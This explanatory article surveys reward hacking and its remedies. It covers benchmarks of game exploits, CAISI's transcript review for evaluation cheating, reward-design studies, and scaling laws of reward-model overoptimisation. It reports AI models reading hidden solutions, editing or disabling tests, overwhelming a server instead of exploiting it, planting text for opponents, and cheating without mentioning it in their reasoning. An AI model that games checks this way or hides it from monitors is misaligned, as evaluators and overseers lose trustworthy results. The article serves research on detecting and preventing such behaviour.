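The researchers tested 12 models, each on five series of three games per environment. The table gives the share of series in which a model used the exploit at least once.

| Model | Read the solution | Used a bug | Read opponent's instructions | Added text for opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
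| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5-Codex | 23.6% | 40% | 26.5% | 2.9% |
| o3 | 29.1% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% |
| Average of all 12 | 12.7% | 34.8% | 17.5% | 3.8% |

A model's rate for one exploit is a poor predictor of its rate for another. Gemini 3.1 Pro used bugs less than any other model but was by far the most likely to plant text for its opponent. Small differences are weak evidence, however, because only five games contained a bug. That gives 25 series per model, so the gap between 28% and 40% is three series.

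In further experiments, five of the models generally used more exploits in harder games, such as Wordle with two guesses instead of six. Forbidding hacks made exploits less frequent but did not eliminate them, and threatening to replace a model that lost had little effect. In series of ten Wordle games, models often played several before first reading the solution, but after that they almost always read it again.

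Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 read the hidden solution every time the prompt told them where it was, and never when they had to look for it. An exploit rate of zero can therefore mean either that a model declined to use the exploit or that it never found it.

The program can detect that a model opened the file, but not why. The Wordle prompt mentioned the file system and did not forbid reading other files, so a model might look around out of curiosity. A weak model might also make an illegal move by mistake. Roth and colleagues respond that some models wrote in their reasoning that they were exploiting a bug, and that repeated use is hard to attribute to chance. The method also finds only the exploits its designers planted, and they must start with a game that has no other bugs.

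Evaluators can detect cheating without foreseeing the exploit by giving models impossible tasks. No honest solution can pass, so any pass means the model cheated. *Background*, by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes how researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in most cases. More capable models generally cheated more, which was not the case in AISI's tests.

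For persuasive text, researchers can instead test the grader by counting how many planted errors it accepts, much as Lyu and colleagues did before training. This measures known weaknesses, but a policy may later produce errors that nobody thought to include.

### Reading transcripts

A game agent leaves a record of its moves. A language model working as an agent also leaves commands, code and written reasoning, which people and other models can search for exploits that nobody planted.

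In 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI described a tool that searched the centre's old test transcripts for cheating. They count a solution as cheating if it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the task works in practice. Reviewers therefore do not have to work out what the model understood or intended.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a procedure in which three language models review each transcript. Each model also receives a list of known ways to cheat on the benchmark, examples of what does and does not count as cheating, the original score and the intended solution. Each rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and the tool reports cases that average at least 5. People then checked every successful case.

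The rates of successful cheating were low. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, models solved the task by cheating in 0.3% of transcripts, for example by finding a published walkthrough online. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real software bugs, they relied on a newer version of the software in 0.1% of transcripts and gamed the tests in 0.2%, for example by disabling the failing check. The rate was 4.8% on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, which asks models to attack a server through a specific vulnerability. Some models overwhelmed the server with data instead, and the scoring program detected only that the server had stopped responding.

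These figures are lower bounds, but they show why reading a few transcripts is not enough. At a rate of 0.3%, someone who reads 100 random transcripts has a 74% chance of seeing no successful cheating. It takes about 1,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

Failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. CAISI found that all 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and none succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, several models edited the test files, which had no effect because the scoring system restores them before grading. Such attempts don't show up in a reward curve because they earn nothing. But they are evidence that a model is inclined to try exploits, and they could start to succeed if someone changed the scoring system.

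According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the reviewers mistook legitimate solutions for cheating, especially on hacking puzzles, but became much more reliable once they had the intended solution. Clearer task rules also reduced false alarms. CAISI deliberately began with reviewers that flagged too much, including any internet search, and used human checks to refine the criteria.

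*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) includes a scanner that finds missing commands by matching text patterns. A second scanner uses a language model to look for signs that an agent suspects it is being tested, which would help researchers interpret results from planted exploits.

Essays and advice have no intended solution for reviewers to compare them with, so a reviewer has to judge the argument itself and may miss the same errors the grader missed. Deshpande and colleagues found that even in programming sessions, detectors often failed to flag an exploit because the user in the transcript had accepted the work.

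A language model's written reasoning can help a reviewer detect exploits, but AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. AISI's monitor therefore labels actions as well as reasoning, and people review the transcripts behind AISI's published capability results.

### Where each method works

The table shows how the methods apply to bugs in simulators, exploits of test or scoring code, and text that persuades a grader to accept a wrong answer.

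| Method | Assumption | Simulator bugs | Test-code exploits | Persuasive text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching behaviour | The viewer can see the failure | Usually works | Works if the viewer reads the right code | Fails if the viewer knows no more than the grader |
| Hidden check | Someone can measure true performance | Works if the check covers the purpose of the task | Held-out tests catch wrong programs, but not only cheats | Works for known answers; partial for essays and advice |
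| Comparison with trusted behaviour | Exploits look unusual | Unreliable in Pan and colleagues' tests of faulty rewards | Better with groups of runs, but misses many exploits | Likely to miss errors the starting model already made |
| Planted exploits | The agent treats planted flaws like accidental ones | Works for known flaws | Works for known flaws that the model can find | Tests the grader on known errors only |
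| Transcript review | The record shows the exploit and the reviewer recognises it | Only moves to examine | Works best when reviewers have the intended solution | The text may persuade the reviewer too |

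## Repairing the reward, the simulator or the grader

Once developers detect an exploit, they usually repair the flaw behind it and train again. A good repair stops the exploit from earning reward without changing the reward for honest work. This is often possible when the flaw is a rule in a program, but it is harder when the flaw is a preference that a grader has learned, because the same preference may also raise the scores of good answers.

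### Changing a rule or changing the reward

Dharna and colleagues recommend changing the reward when the agent gets a high score within the rules, and changing the environment when it gets around the rules. The hide-and-seek designers did both, adding a penalty to the reward and walls to the environment, while the StarCraft designers changed what happened at the boundary.

Some rules prevent exploits even though nobody designed them to. In simulated walking tasks, an episode usually ends when the robot's torso drops below a certain height, which saves computing time and makes learning more stable. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed this rule to see what other gaits a search would find. The robot immediately fell over and pushed itself along with its hips, its feet hardly touching the ground.

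Changing the reward is riskier, because people find it hard to foresee what a new reward will encourage. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, an hour to train an agent in a small grid game. The agent's goal was to be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. Food and water were in different corners, and the agent could eat only when it was not thirsty. Participants chose a learning algorithm and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

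A simple reward of 1 point for every step without hunger and nothing otherwise would have worked. All the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of the participants added other rewards to guide the agent. For 16 of the 30 participants, the best policy under the final reward was not the intended one in at least some layouts of the game.

One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The ranking is sensible, but the best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever. Suppose the agent walks nine steps to the food, eats for ten steps until it gets thirsty, and walks nine steps back. It earns 2.7 points on the way there and 10 for eating, then loses about 9 on the way back, which leaves 3.7. It could earn up to 8.4 by spending the same 28 steps at the water.

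Most participants (83%) chose their reward values by rating how good each situation was. Only 30% mentioned that an agent maximises the sum of its rewards over time. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the faulty rewards.

Trial and error did not reliably correct these mistakes, and it also tended to make participants fit their rewards to the algorithm they were using. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easiest layouts. They retrained agents on all of these participants' rewards with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a reward that the participant had tried and dropped did much better than the final one with at least one of the algorithms.

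The researchers also ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents learned from them. When they changed only the learning rate or the discount factor, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one. A reward that seems repaired may therefore only suit the agent that the designer tested. The evidence comes from one small game and one-hour sessions, but designing rewards by trial and error is the usual practice. In a separate survey, 92% of 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward this way.

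### A simulator learned from data

In most games, programmers write the simulator and can correct a faulty line. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) instead trained neural networks to imitate a scenario from the video game Doom in which the agent has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot across a room. From 10,000 episodes of random play, the networks learned to predict what would happen next, including whether the agent would die. The researchers then trained a small controller entirely inside these predictions. It earned a point for each time step it survived, up to 2,100.

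In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that, in some episodes, kept the monsters from shooting at all. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving in certain ways. Neither trick works in the real game. The network's predictions were wrong in situations unlike its training data, and the controller had learned to create those situations. The controller could also read the network's internal state, which made the errors easier to find.

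This exploit resembles the exploitation of a reward model more closely than any other found by game agents. A reward model also learns from limited data and replaces something more expensive, and training pushes the policy towards answers unlike those in the data. Neither problem can be fixed by correcting a faulty line of code.

Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the predictions noisier. Their network gives probabilities for several possible next moments, and a setting called the temperature controls how randomly the program picks among them. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested it in the real game:

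| Temperature | Score in the learned simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, the simulator's monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so it scored almost perfectly there without finding a clever exploit. In the real game, it did slightly worse than random play. Raising the temperature added noise, which made fireballs appear and move less predictably, so tricks that relied on an exact response from the simulator stopped working. Too much noise made the simulator too hard to learn from.

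Adding noise to a reward model's scores would not have the same effect. If the noise averages zero, an overrated answer still has the highest score on average, and training will still favour it. The noise in Doom helped because it changed what happened to the controller, and a single unexpected fireball could end the episode. Finding the best temperature also required testing in the real game. A language model would need a hidden check in its place.

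For harder games, they also suggest letting the trained agent play the real game, then adding its experiences to the data and retraining the simulator. Adversarial training for reward models, described below, uses the same idea.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers often add bonuses for progress, and an agent may collect these forever without reaching the goal. For this common kind of faulty reward, a mathematical guarantee replaces trial and error. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a simulated bicycle from 1998 whose designers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles.

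Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential-based bonuses, which reward only changes in the fixed value Φ of each state, cannot cause this problem. With a discount factor γ, almost all the terms cancel over an episode of *n* moves:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If Φ is zero at the end of every episode, the bonuses add up to −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the agent started. They change every policy's total reward by the same amount, so the policy that was best without the bonuses is still best with them.

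On a course with four points whose values of Φ are 0, 3, 6 and 9, and with γ = 1, an agent that passes all four and returns to the first receives bonuses of 3, 3, 3 and −9, which add up to zero. If the designer had given 3 points for each step forward and deducted nothing for the return, each lap would earn 9 points. With a prize of 50 points for finishing, an agent that went straight to the finish would then earn 59 points, but one that circled seven times without finishing would earn 63.

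*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that a bonus of any other form can make a worse policy the best one, unless the designer knows enough about the environment to rule this out.

Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, an agent that receives such bonuses learns exactly as it would if it received none but started with Φ included in its estimates of how good each state is. The bonuses therefore give the agent a better first guess without changing its goal. However, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successful work on robots has used simpler bonuses that lack this guarantee.

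The theorem also applies to text, where the state is the text so far and each new word is a move. Suppose a developer wants a model to check its work and gives it 1 point for every sentence that announces a check. The model could write ten empty announcements and earn 10 points. If the developer instead sets Φ to the number of announcements so far, and to zero when the answer ends, the model loses those 10 points at the end.

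But most exploits that language models learn come from the final grade. If a judge gives 1 point to a convincing wrong answer and 0 to an honest admission of doubt, the bonuses add the same total to both, and the wrong answer stays 1 point ahead. When training scores only complete answers, as GRPO usually does, the bonuses have no effect because GRPO subtracts the group's average. The theorem protects against badly chosen hints, but not against a mistaken grade. To correct the grade, developers have to change which answer scores highest, and a potential-based bonus cannot do that.

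### Hardening an agent's environment

When a language model works as an agent with files and tools, many of its exploits depend on access it does not need. Removing this access is much like patching a game. In one task in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a model had to extract certain request numbers from a 50-megabyte log. OpenAI's o3 found a folder of metadata that contained the finished list and copied it in two steps instead of the usual eight or so. Without the folder, o3 solved the task honestly.

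The benchmark tested four such measures on 13 models, the newest of which was Claude Opus 4.5:

| Environment | Runs with exploits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.5% |
| Randomised file names or codes in intermediate results | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| No access to unnecessary files | 4.1% |
| Protected grading code and strict output formats | 3.8% |
| All four measures | 0.8% |

The models solved 83.2% of the tasks in the ordinary environment and 82.8% in the hardened one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The measures removed most of the exploits and left honest work about as easy as before. Their separate reductions in the exploit rate add up to 8.5 percentage points, more than the 6.5 points there were to remove, so they must block some of the same exploits.

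The ordinary environment was a fair baseline because it resembled public benchmarks such as SWE-bench, where test files are in a folder that the agent can read.

However, none of the models had been trained in the hardened environment. A model trained there might learn to exploit the environment's remaining flaws. The benchmark also uses fixed rules to detect exploits, so it could miss new kinds, and the true rate may be higher than 0.8%.

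Closing flaws is only part of the repair, because whether a model exploits one also depends on how hard the honest solution is. In harder versions of the tasks, which had the same flaws but typically took 23 steps to solve honestly instead of 12, o3's exploit rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 0% to 1.8%. That increase alone could be chance, but the rate rose for all 13 models. The benchmark's paper predicts that hardening will bring diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits, unless evaluators keep improving it.

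Some grader repairs work the same way. Hiding a puzzle's comments from the model that labels it removes one way to influence the grader, as does making a judge commit to its own solution before it compares answers. Neither repair requires deciding how much a good comment or a confident tone should count.

### Correcting one bias at a time

When a reward model prefers long answers, developers can only change how much length affects the score, because every answer has a length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a correction can shift the problem to another feature.

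They used GRPO and a public reward model to train a model with 3 billion parameters, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. They trained four models with each penalty.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

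With the penalty, the model's answers became shorter, as intended, but it also expressed more confidence, and its confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only those would have judged the training a success. Training without the penalty left both confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the shift in confidence.

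The likely reason is that doubts take up words. Reward models tend to favour confident answers, and a penalty on length makes expressions of doubt more expensive. With some invented scores and a penalty of 1 point per 100 tokens:

| Answer | Tokens | Original score | Score after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with reasons and doubts | 300 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Right, with doubts only | 200 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
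| Wrong, short and confident | 150 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Although the length penalty does not depend on confidence, it moves the confident wrong answer from second place to first. The reward model had already overrated this answer, but it also gave longer answers higher scores, which had kept a better, longer answer in first place.

The experiment does not prove that overconfidence made the model less accurate. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points, while accuracy fell by 15. Shorter answers may also have left the model less room to work out or recall a fact. Either way, the model became worse in a way that a developer could not detect from the length of its answers. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, so it shows that substitution can happen, but not how often.

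Other features of a reply, such as sycophancy, may also be linked to its length. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A penalty on length could therefore encourage sycophancy, although it did not measurably do so in the training experiment.

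### Why tests miss the substitution

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. If they chose the correction to stop length from affecting scores in that set, the test is bound to show success. Training then produces a policy that writes different answers, in which length, confidence and quality may be related differently.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can determine how correcting a reward model will affect the policy trained with it, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test set, but different starting policies. The test results are identical, but the trained policies differ. One improves, another improves but picks up a new bias, a third exchanges one bias for another without improving, and the last becomes worse because the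 correction went too far.

They also prove that measuring the trained policies' own answers is enough to distinguish these outcomes, provided the measurements cover true quality and every feature that should not affect the reward. In practice, nobody has a complete list of such features. The researchers recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with two different starting models.

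Of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed, none came with the evidence needed to rule out that it had replaced one flaw with another. They retested one that adjusts scores for length after training. It reduced the average correlation between score and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037, but this figure pooled answers to different prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and three of them depended on length more strongly than before. When the researchers used the corrected scores to select answers to school mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 points with one of the models. Fein and colleagues' correction for length performed better, and still improved results for four of the five reward models.

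### Do patched games show the same succession?

Game agents also move on to other exploits after a repair. The clearest case is hide-and-seek, where the agents exploited the simulator's physics after the designers enclosed the arena. Dharna and colleagues describe StarCraft as another case, in which the agents began to run out of bounds once the designers patched the shield exploit. But Foerster recalls that the agents ran away in the first experiments without reward shaping, where farming shields would have earned nothing. The two exploits probably arose under different versions of the reward, so they are weak evidence that one replaced the other.

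In games, one exploit follows another for a different reason than in language models. A wall around the hide-and-seek arena doesn't change the reward for anything that happens inside it, including box surfing, which the seekers needed hundreds of millions of episodes to discover. A length penalty on a language model changes the score of every answer at once, including good answers that need the space. The model already writes the kind of confident answers that benefit from the penalty, so it doesn't have to discover them.

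Lyu and colleagues' experiment with masked patterns lies between the two. Their rule rejected one empty answer and left all other scores alone, as a patch in a game would. But the policy was already writing other empty answers that the judge accepted, and it soon exploited one of those instead. A precise patch prevents side effects on honest work, but it does not delay exploitation for long if the policy already has another exploit.

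### Finding the flaws before training does

Repairs often uncover further flaws, so developers have reason to search for several before they train the policy they intend to release. In a game, they can train agents on an unfinished version and watch for absurd play. The hide-and-seek agents revealed errors in the simulator's physics this way, though they weren't trained for that purpose. Booth and colleagues also mention a tool by He and Dragan (2021) that shows designers situations where a draft reward would encourage the wrong behaviour.

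The counterpart for language models is adversarial training, in which one model searches for answers that the grader overrates and the grader then learns to reject them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained an attacker by reinforcement learning for this purpose. An attacker that only sought high scores might simply write good answers, so they used a second reward model as a rough check on quality. The attacker's reward was

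$$R_{attack} = R_{target} - \lambda\,R_{second}$$

as long as the target scored the answer above the average for an ordinary model. If it did not, the attacker received a much lower reward. The weight λ was about 10, which made a low score from the second model very valuable. With equal weights, only 16% of the attacks succeeded in a simulated test, compared with 93% for the full method.

Researchers attacked three leading reward models and found a different weakness in each. One gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Human judges agreed that the overrated answer was worse than an ordinary one in 79% to 100% of cases. Training an ordinary policy for far too long was a much less reliable way to find such errors, exposing them in only 18% to 24% of cases.

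Bukharin and colleagues repaired a reward model by adding about 1,000 pairs to its training data. Each pair had an ordinary answer as the preferred response and an attack as the rejected one, so no person had to label anything. They retrained the reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attacks no longer worked.

Language models trained on the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained on an ordinary one. Their best results were only slightly better, so the main benefit was that training could run longer before it went wrong. The procedure used about three times as much compute as standard RLHF. Using more than about 1,000 attacks made the results worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar. In the realistic version of this test, other models judged quality, and they may have had blind spots of their own.

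A reward model that resists one attacker may still fail against another. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) describes a policy that learned to produce scrambled text that a reward model always scored above GPT-5's answers.

The method also works better on glitches than on plausible errors. The attacker was rewarded for text that one reward model scored highly and another did not, such as gibberish or text with missing punctuation. If both models overrate the same persuasive mistake, the attacker earns nothing by writing it, so the mistake never enters the training data. Zhou's judges shared many such mistakes even though they came from three companies. In a game, a tester who watches a seeker surf across the arena on a box can see that something is wrong without a second simulator.

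## Limiting how hard the reward is optimised

Developers seldom know which flaws remain in a reward after fixing the ones they found, but they can still limit how far training pushes the policy towards high scores. If a reward model scores ordinary answers accurately but not strange ones, a policy that stays close to ordinary answers will earn most of its reward without exploiting the reward model's errors.

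### How true reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as a policy optimises a flawed reward model harder. Having people judge every stage would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, stood in for the human raters. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. A policy then optimised a proxy's score, while the gold model's score counted as the true reward.

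The researchers measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence:

$$KL = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{start}(y)}$$

This is zero for identical policies and grows as the new policy favours answers that the starting model rarely wrote. For best-of-N selection it equals ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, so picking the best of 16 answers gives a KL of about 1.8. The researchers set the true reward of the starting policy to zero, wrote *d* for the square root of the KL, and found that two curves fitted their results:

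$$R_{best\text{-}of\text{-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{RL}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Roughly, α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. Each has its own values for each method. The slope of the first curve is α − 2β*d*, and the slope of the second is α − β − β ln *d*. Setting them to zero gives the peaks, shown here with some invented coefficients:

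| | Best-of-N selection | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance *d* at the peak | $\alpha/(2\beta)$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| True reward at the peak | $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$ | $\beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Example coefficients | α = 1, β = 0.2 | α = 1, β = 0.4 |
| Peak in the example | 1.25 at *d* = 2.5 | 1.79 at *d* = 4.5 |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | 5 | 12.2 |

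In the best-of-N example, the peak corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Beyond *d* = 5, the chosen answers would be worse than the starting model's average answer, although the proxy would score them higher than those chosen at any smaller *d*.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

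Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so the true reward peaked later and higher. Policy size mattered less, since the true reward peaked at almost the same distance for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. These smooth curves differ from the sudden drops Pan and colleagues found at certain levels of capability in control tasks.

The curves measure only the proxy's failure to imitate the gold model. If human raters like flattery and the gold model has learned this preference from them, flattery counts as true reward. Gao and colleagues also warn that the curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

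Training new reward models on fresh data should postpone the fall in true reward. If developers cover the same distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final true reward rises by β*d* ln *k*, assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up. In the example for reinforcement learning, four rounds would add about 2.5 to the peak of 1.8. The researchers derived this from their formula and did not test it.

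### What later work has changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's verdicts as the true reward. Correcting for answer length changed the curve but did not prevent the decline in true reward.

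Gao and colleagues saw that more comparisons helped, but they found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one for a simplified model in which the true rewards of answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the largest KL that developers allow, the gain in true reward is at most about

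$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min(K,\ \ln M)}$$

Setting the KL budget well above ln *M* therefore gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. Doubling the data justifies raising the budget by only about 0.7. Increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million raises the largest possible gain by about 40%.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained proxy reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln *M* fitted the highest true reward closely (R² = 0.992), but ln *M* fitted almost as well (0.990). The difference between the two fits was clearer for the larger proxies. All these results come from selecting or reweighting answers that a fixed model had already written, so it is not yet known whether the formula holds for a policy in training.

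### A starting model as an anchor

Early stopping and the KL penalty both limit how far training moves a model from its starting point. With early stopping, developers end training at a chosen distance or when a hidden check stops improving. With a KL penalty, they subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, so the model must gain more reward to justify moving further from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that the two methods had much the same effect. The penalty let a policy get more proxy reward at a given distance, but no more true reward, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings.

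Liu and colleagues had less success with the penalty. They trained Llama-3.1-8B against a small LLM judge that scored answers without reasoning first, and tried four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. According to their large judge, every policy exploited the small judge about as badly as one trained without a penalty. A heavier penalty might have worked, but it would have left less room for real improvement. Some developers now train models without the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) names GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples.

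A language model makes a useful anchor because it has learned from human writing. Before any reinforcement learning, it writes fluent text and usually tries to answer the question. The reward model has often learned from comparisons of similar answers, so its scores are most reliable for such answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes the starting model as both a "language prior" and a "trust region". Gibberish has an extremely low probability under such a model, so a policy that often writes it receives a large penalty.

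An untrained game agent provides no comparable anchor. If it picks at random among 18 actions, any policy that always takes the same action in a given situation has a KL divergence from it of ln 18, or about 2.9, per move. The penalty per move is therefore the same whether the policy wins the race or circles in the lagoon. It only encourages randomness, like the entropy bonus that failed to help the language models in Çağatan and Zhao's gridworlds. Game researchers can instead build an anchor from recordings of human play, as Baker and colleagues did in Minecraft, or from a program that already plays acceptably.

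The anchor also preserves the starting model's faults. In the formula that Shapira and colleagues used, ideal training with a KL penalty multiplies an answer's starting probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. If a judge accepts both a right answer and a wrong one, they earn the same reward, so training leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged, whatever the size of the penalty. Before training, Zhou's policy wrote about two and a half accepted wrong answers for every accepted right one. On a problem with that ratio, ideal training would make rejected answers rarer, but about 71% of the accepted ones would still be wrong.

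The penalty can undo an improvement. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a penalty happened to make an exploit rarer. A strong penalty restored the starting model's mix of right and wrong accepted answers, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

### Constraining actions or visited states

A penalty can compare two policies by the actions they take in each state or by the states they reach. The action distribution π(*a*|*s*) gives the probability of each action *a* in state *s*. The usual KL penalty compares the two policies' action distributions in the states the new policy visits. Occupancy measures also reflect how often each policy reaches those states.

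Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties of both kinds in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and diabetes treatment, in the tomato-watering gridworld, and in RLHF. In RLHF, a large reward model provided the true reward and a smaller one provided the proxy. The penalties kept each policy close to a base policy, which in the traffic task imitated human drivers.

The diabetes task shows why it matters whether the penalty is on actions or on occupancy. The policy gives insulin to a simulated patient, and the proxy reward prioritises saving money on insulin over the patient's health. A policy can give slightly less insulin than the base policy at every step, so that no single action looks unusual, while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on actions stays small throughout, but a penalty on occupancy grows as glucose drifts.

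The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, with the best penalty strength for each method:

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
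| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as for actions | – |

Without a penalty, every policy performed far worse than its base policy. The penalty on actions prevented this collapse, but it did not improve on the base policy in the pandemic and diabetes tasks. The penalty on occupancy closed about 86% of the gap between the base policy and the policy trained on the true reward in the diabetes task, but only about 11% in the pandemic task.

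The two penalties are equivalent for single answers, which may explain why a penalty on actions has worked reasonably well for chatbots.

These figures use the χ² divergence, which penalises unusual behaviour more heavily than KL does. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio between the new policy's probability and the base policy's, while χ² averages the ratio itself, minus 1. If the new policy does something 1,000 times as often as the base policy, that behaviour counts as 6.9 in the KL average and 999 in the χ² average. In RLHF, the χ² penalty reached 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, a difference smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty.

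Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let *r* be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, Δ a policy's gain over the base policy, and σ the standard deviation of each reward under the base policy. Then

$$\frac{\Delta_{true}}{\sigma_{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{proxy}}{\sigma_{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where χ² compares the two occupancy measures. Suppose *r* is 0.8 and the proxy reward has risen by one standard deviation. With χ² = 1, the true reward must have risen by at least half a standard deviation. With χ² = 4, the formula allows a fall of a quarter. For almost any penalty on action distributions, the researchers prove that no such guarantee is possible in general.

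The table reports the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, but a developer choosing a strength in practice could not identify it without a hidden check. Penalties on occupancy did seem to work over a wider range of strengths, so a rough guess would do less harm.

### Rare answers with enormous scores

A KL penalty relies on the assumption that a large gain in reward requires a large change in the policy. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. They prove that the assumption fails if the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function.

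Suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds *t* is 1/*t*³. One answer in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy that raises the share of such answers to 1% gains at least 10 points of average reward, with a KL from the starting model of only about 0.15. Errors above a million occur once in 10¹⁸ answers. Raising their share to one in 100,000 also gains at least 10 points, but with a KL of about 0.0003. By choosing rarer and rarer answers, a policy can gain the same reward with almost no KL, and its other answers need not be any better than the starting model's.

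This trick fails when the error has light tails. For example, if the chance of an error above *t* is $e^{-t}$, gaining 10 points this way requires a KL of about 10, however large *t* is.

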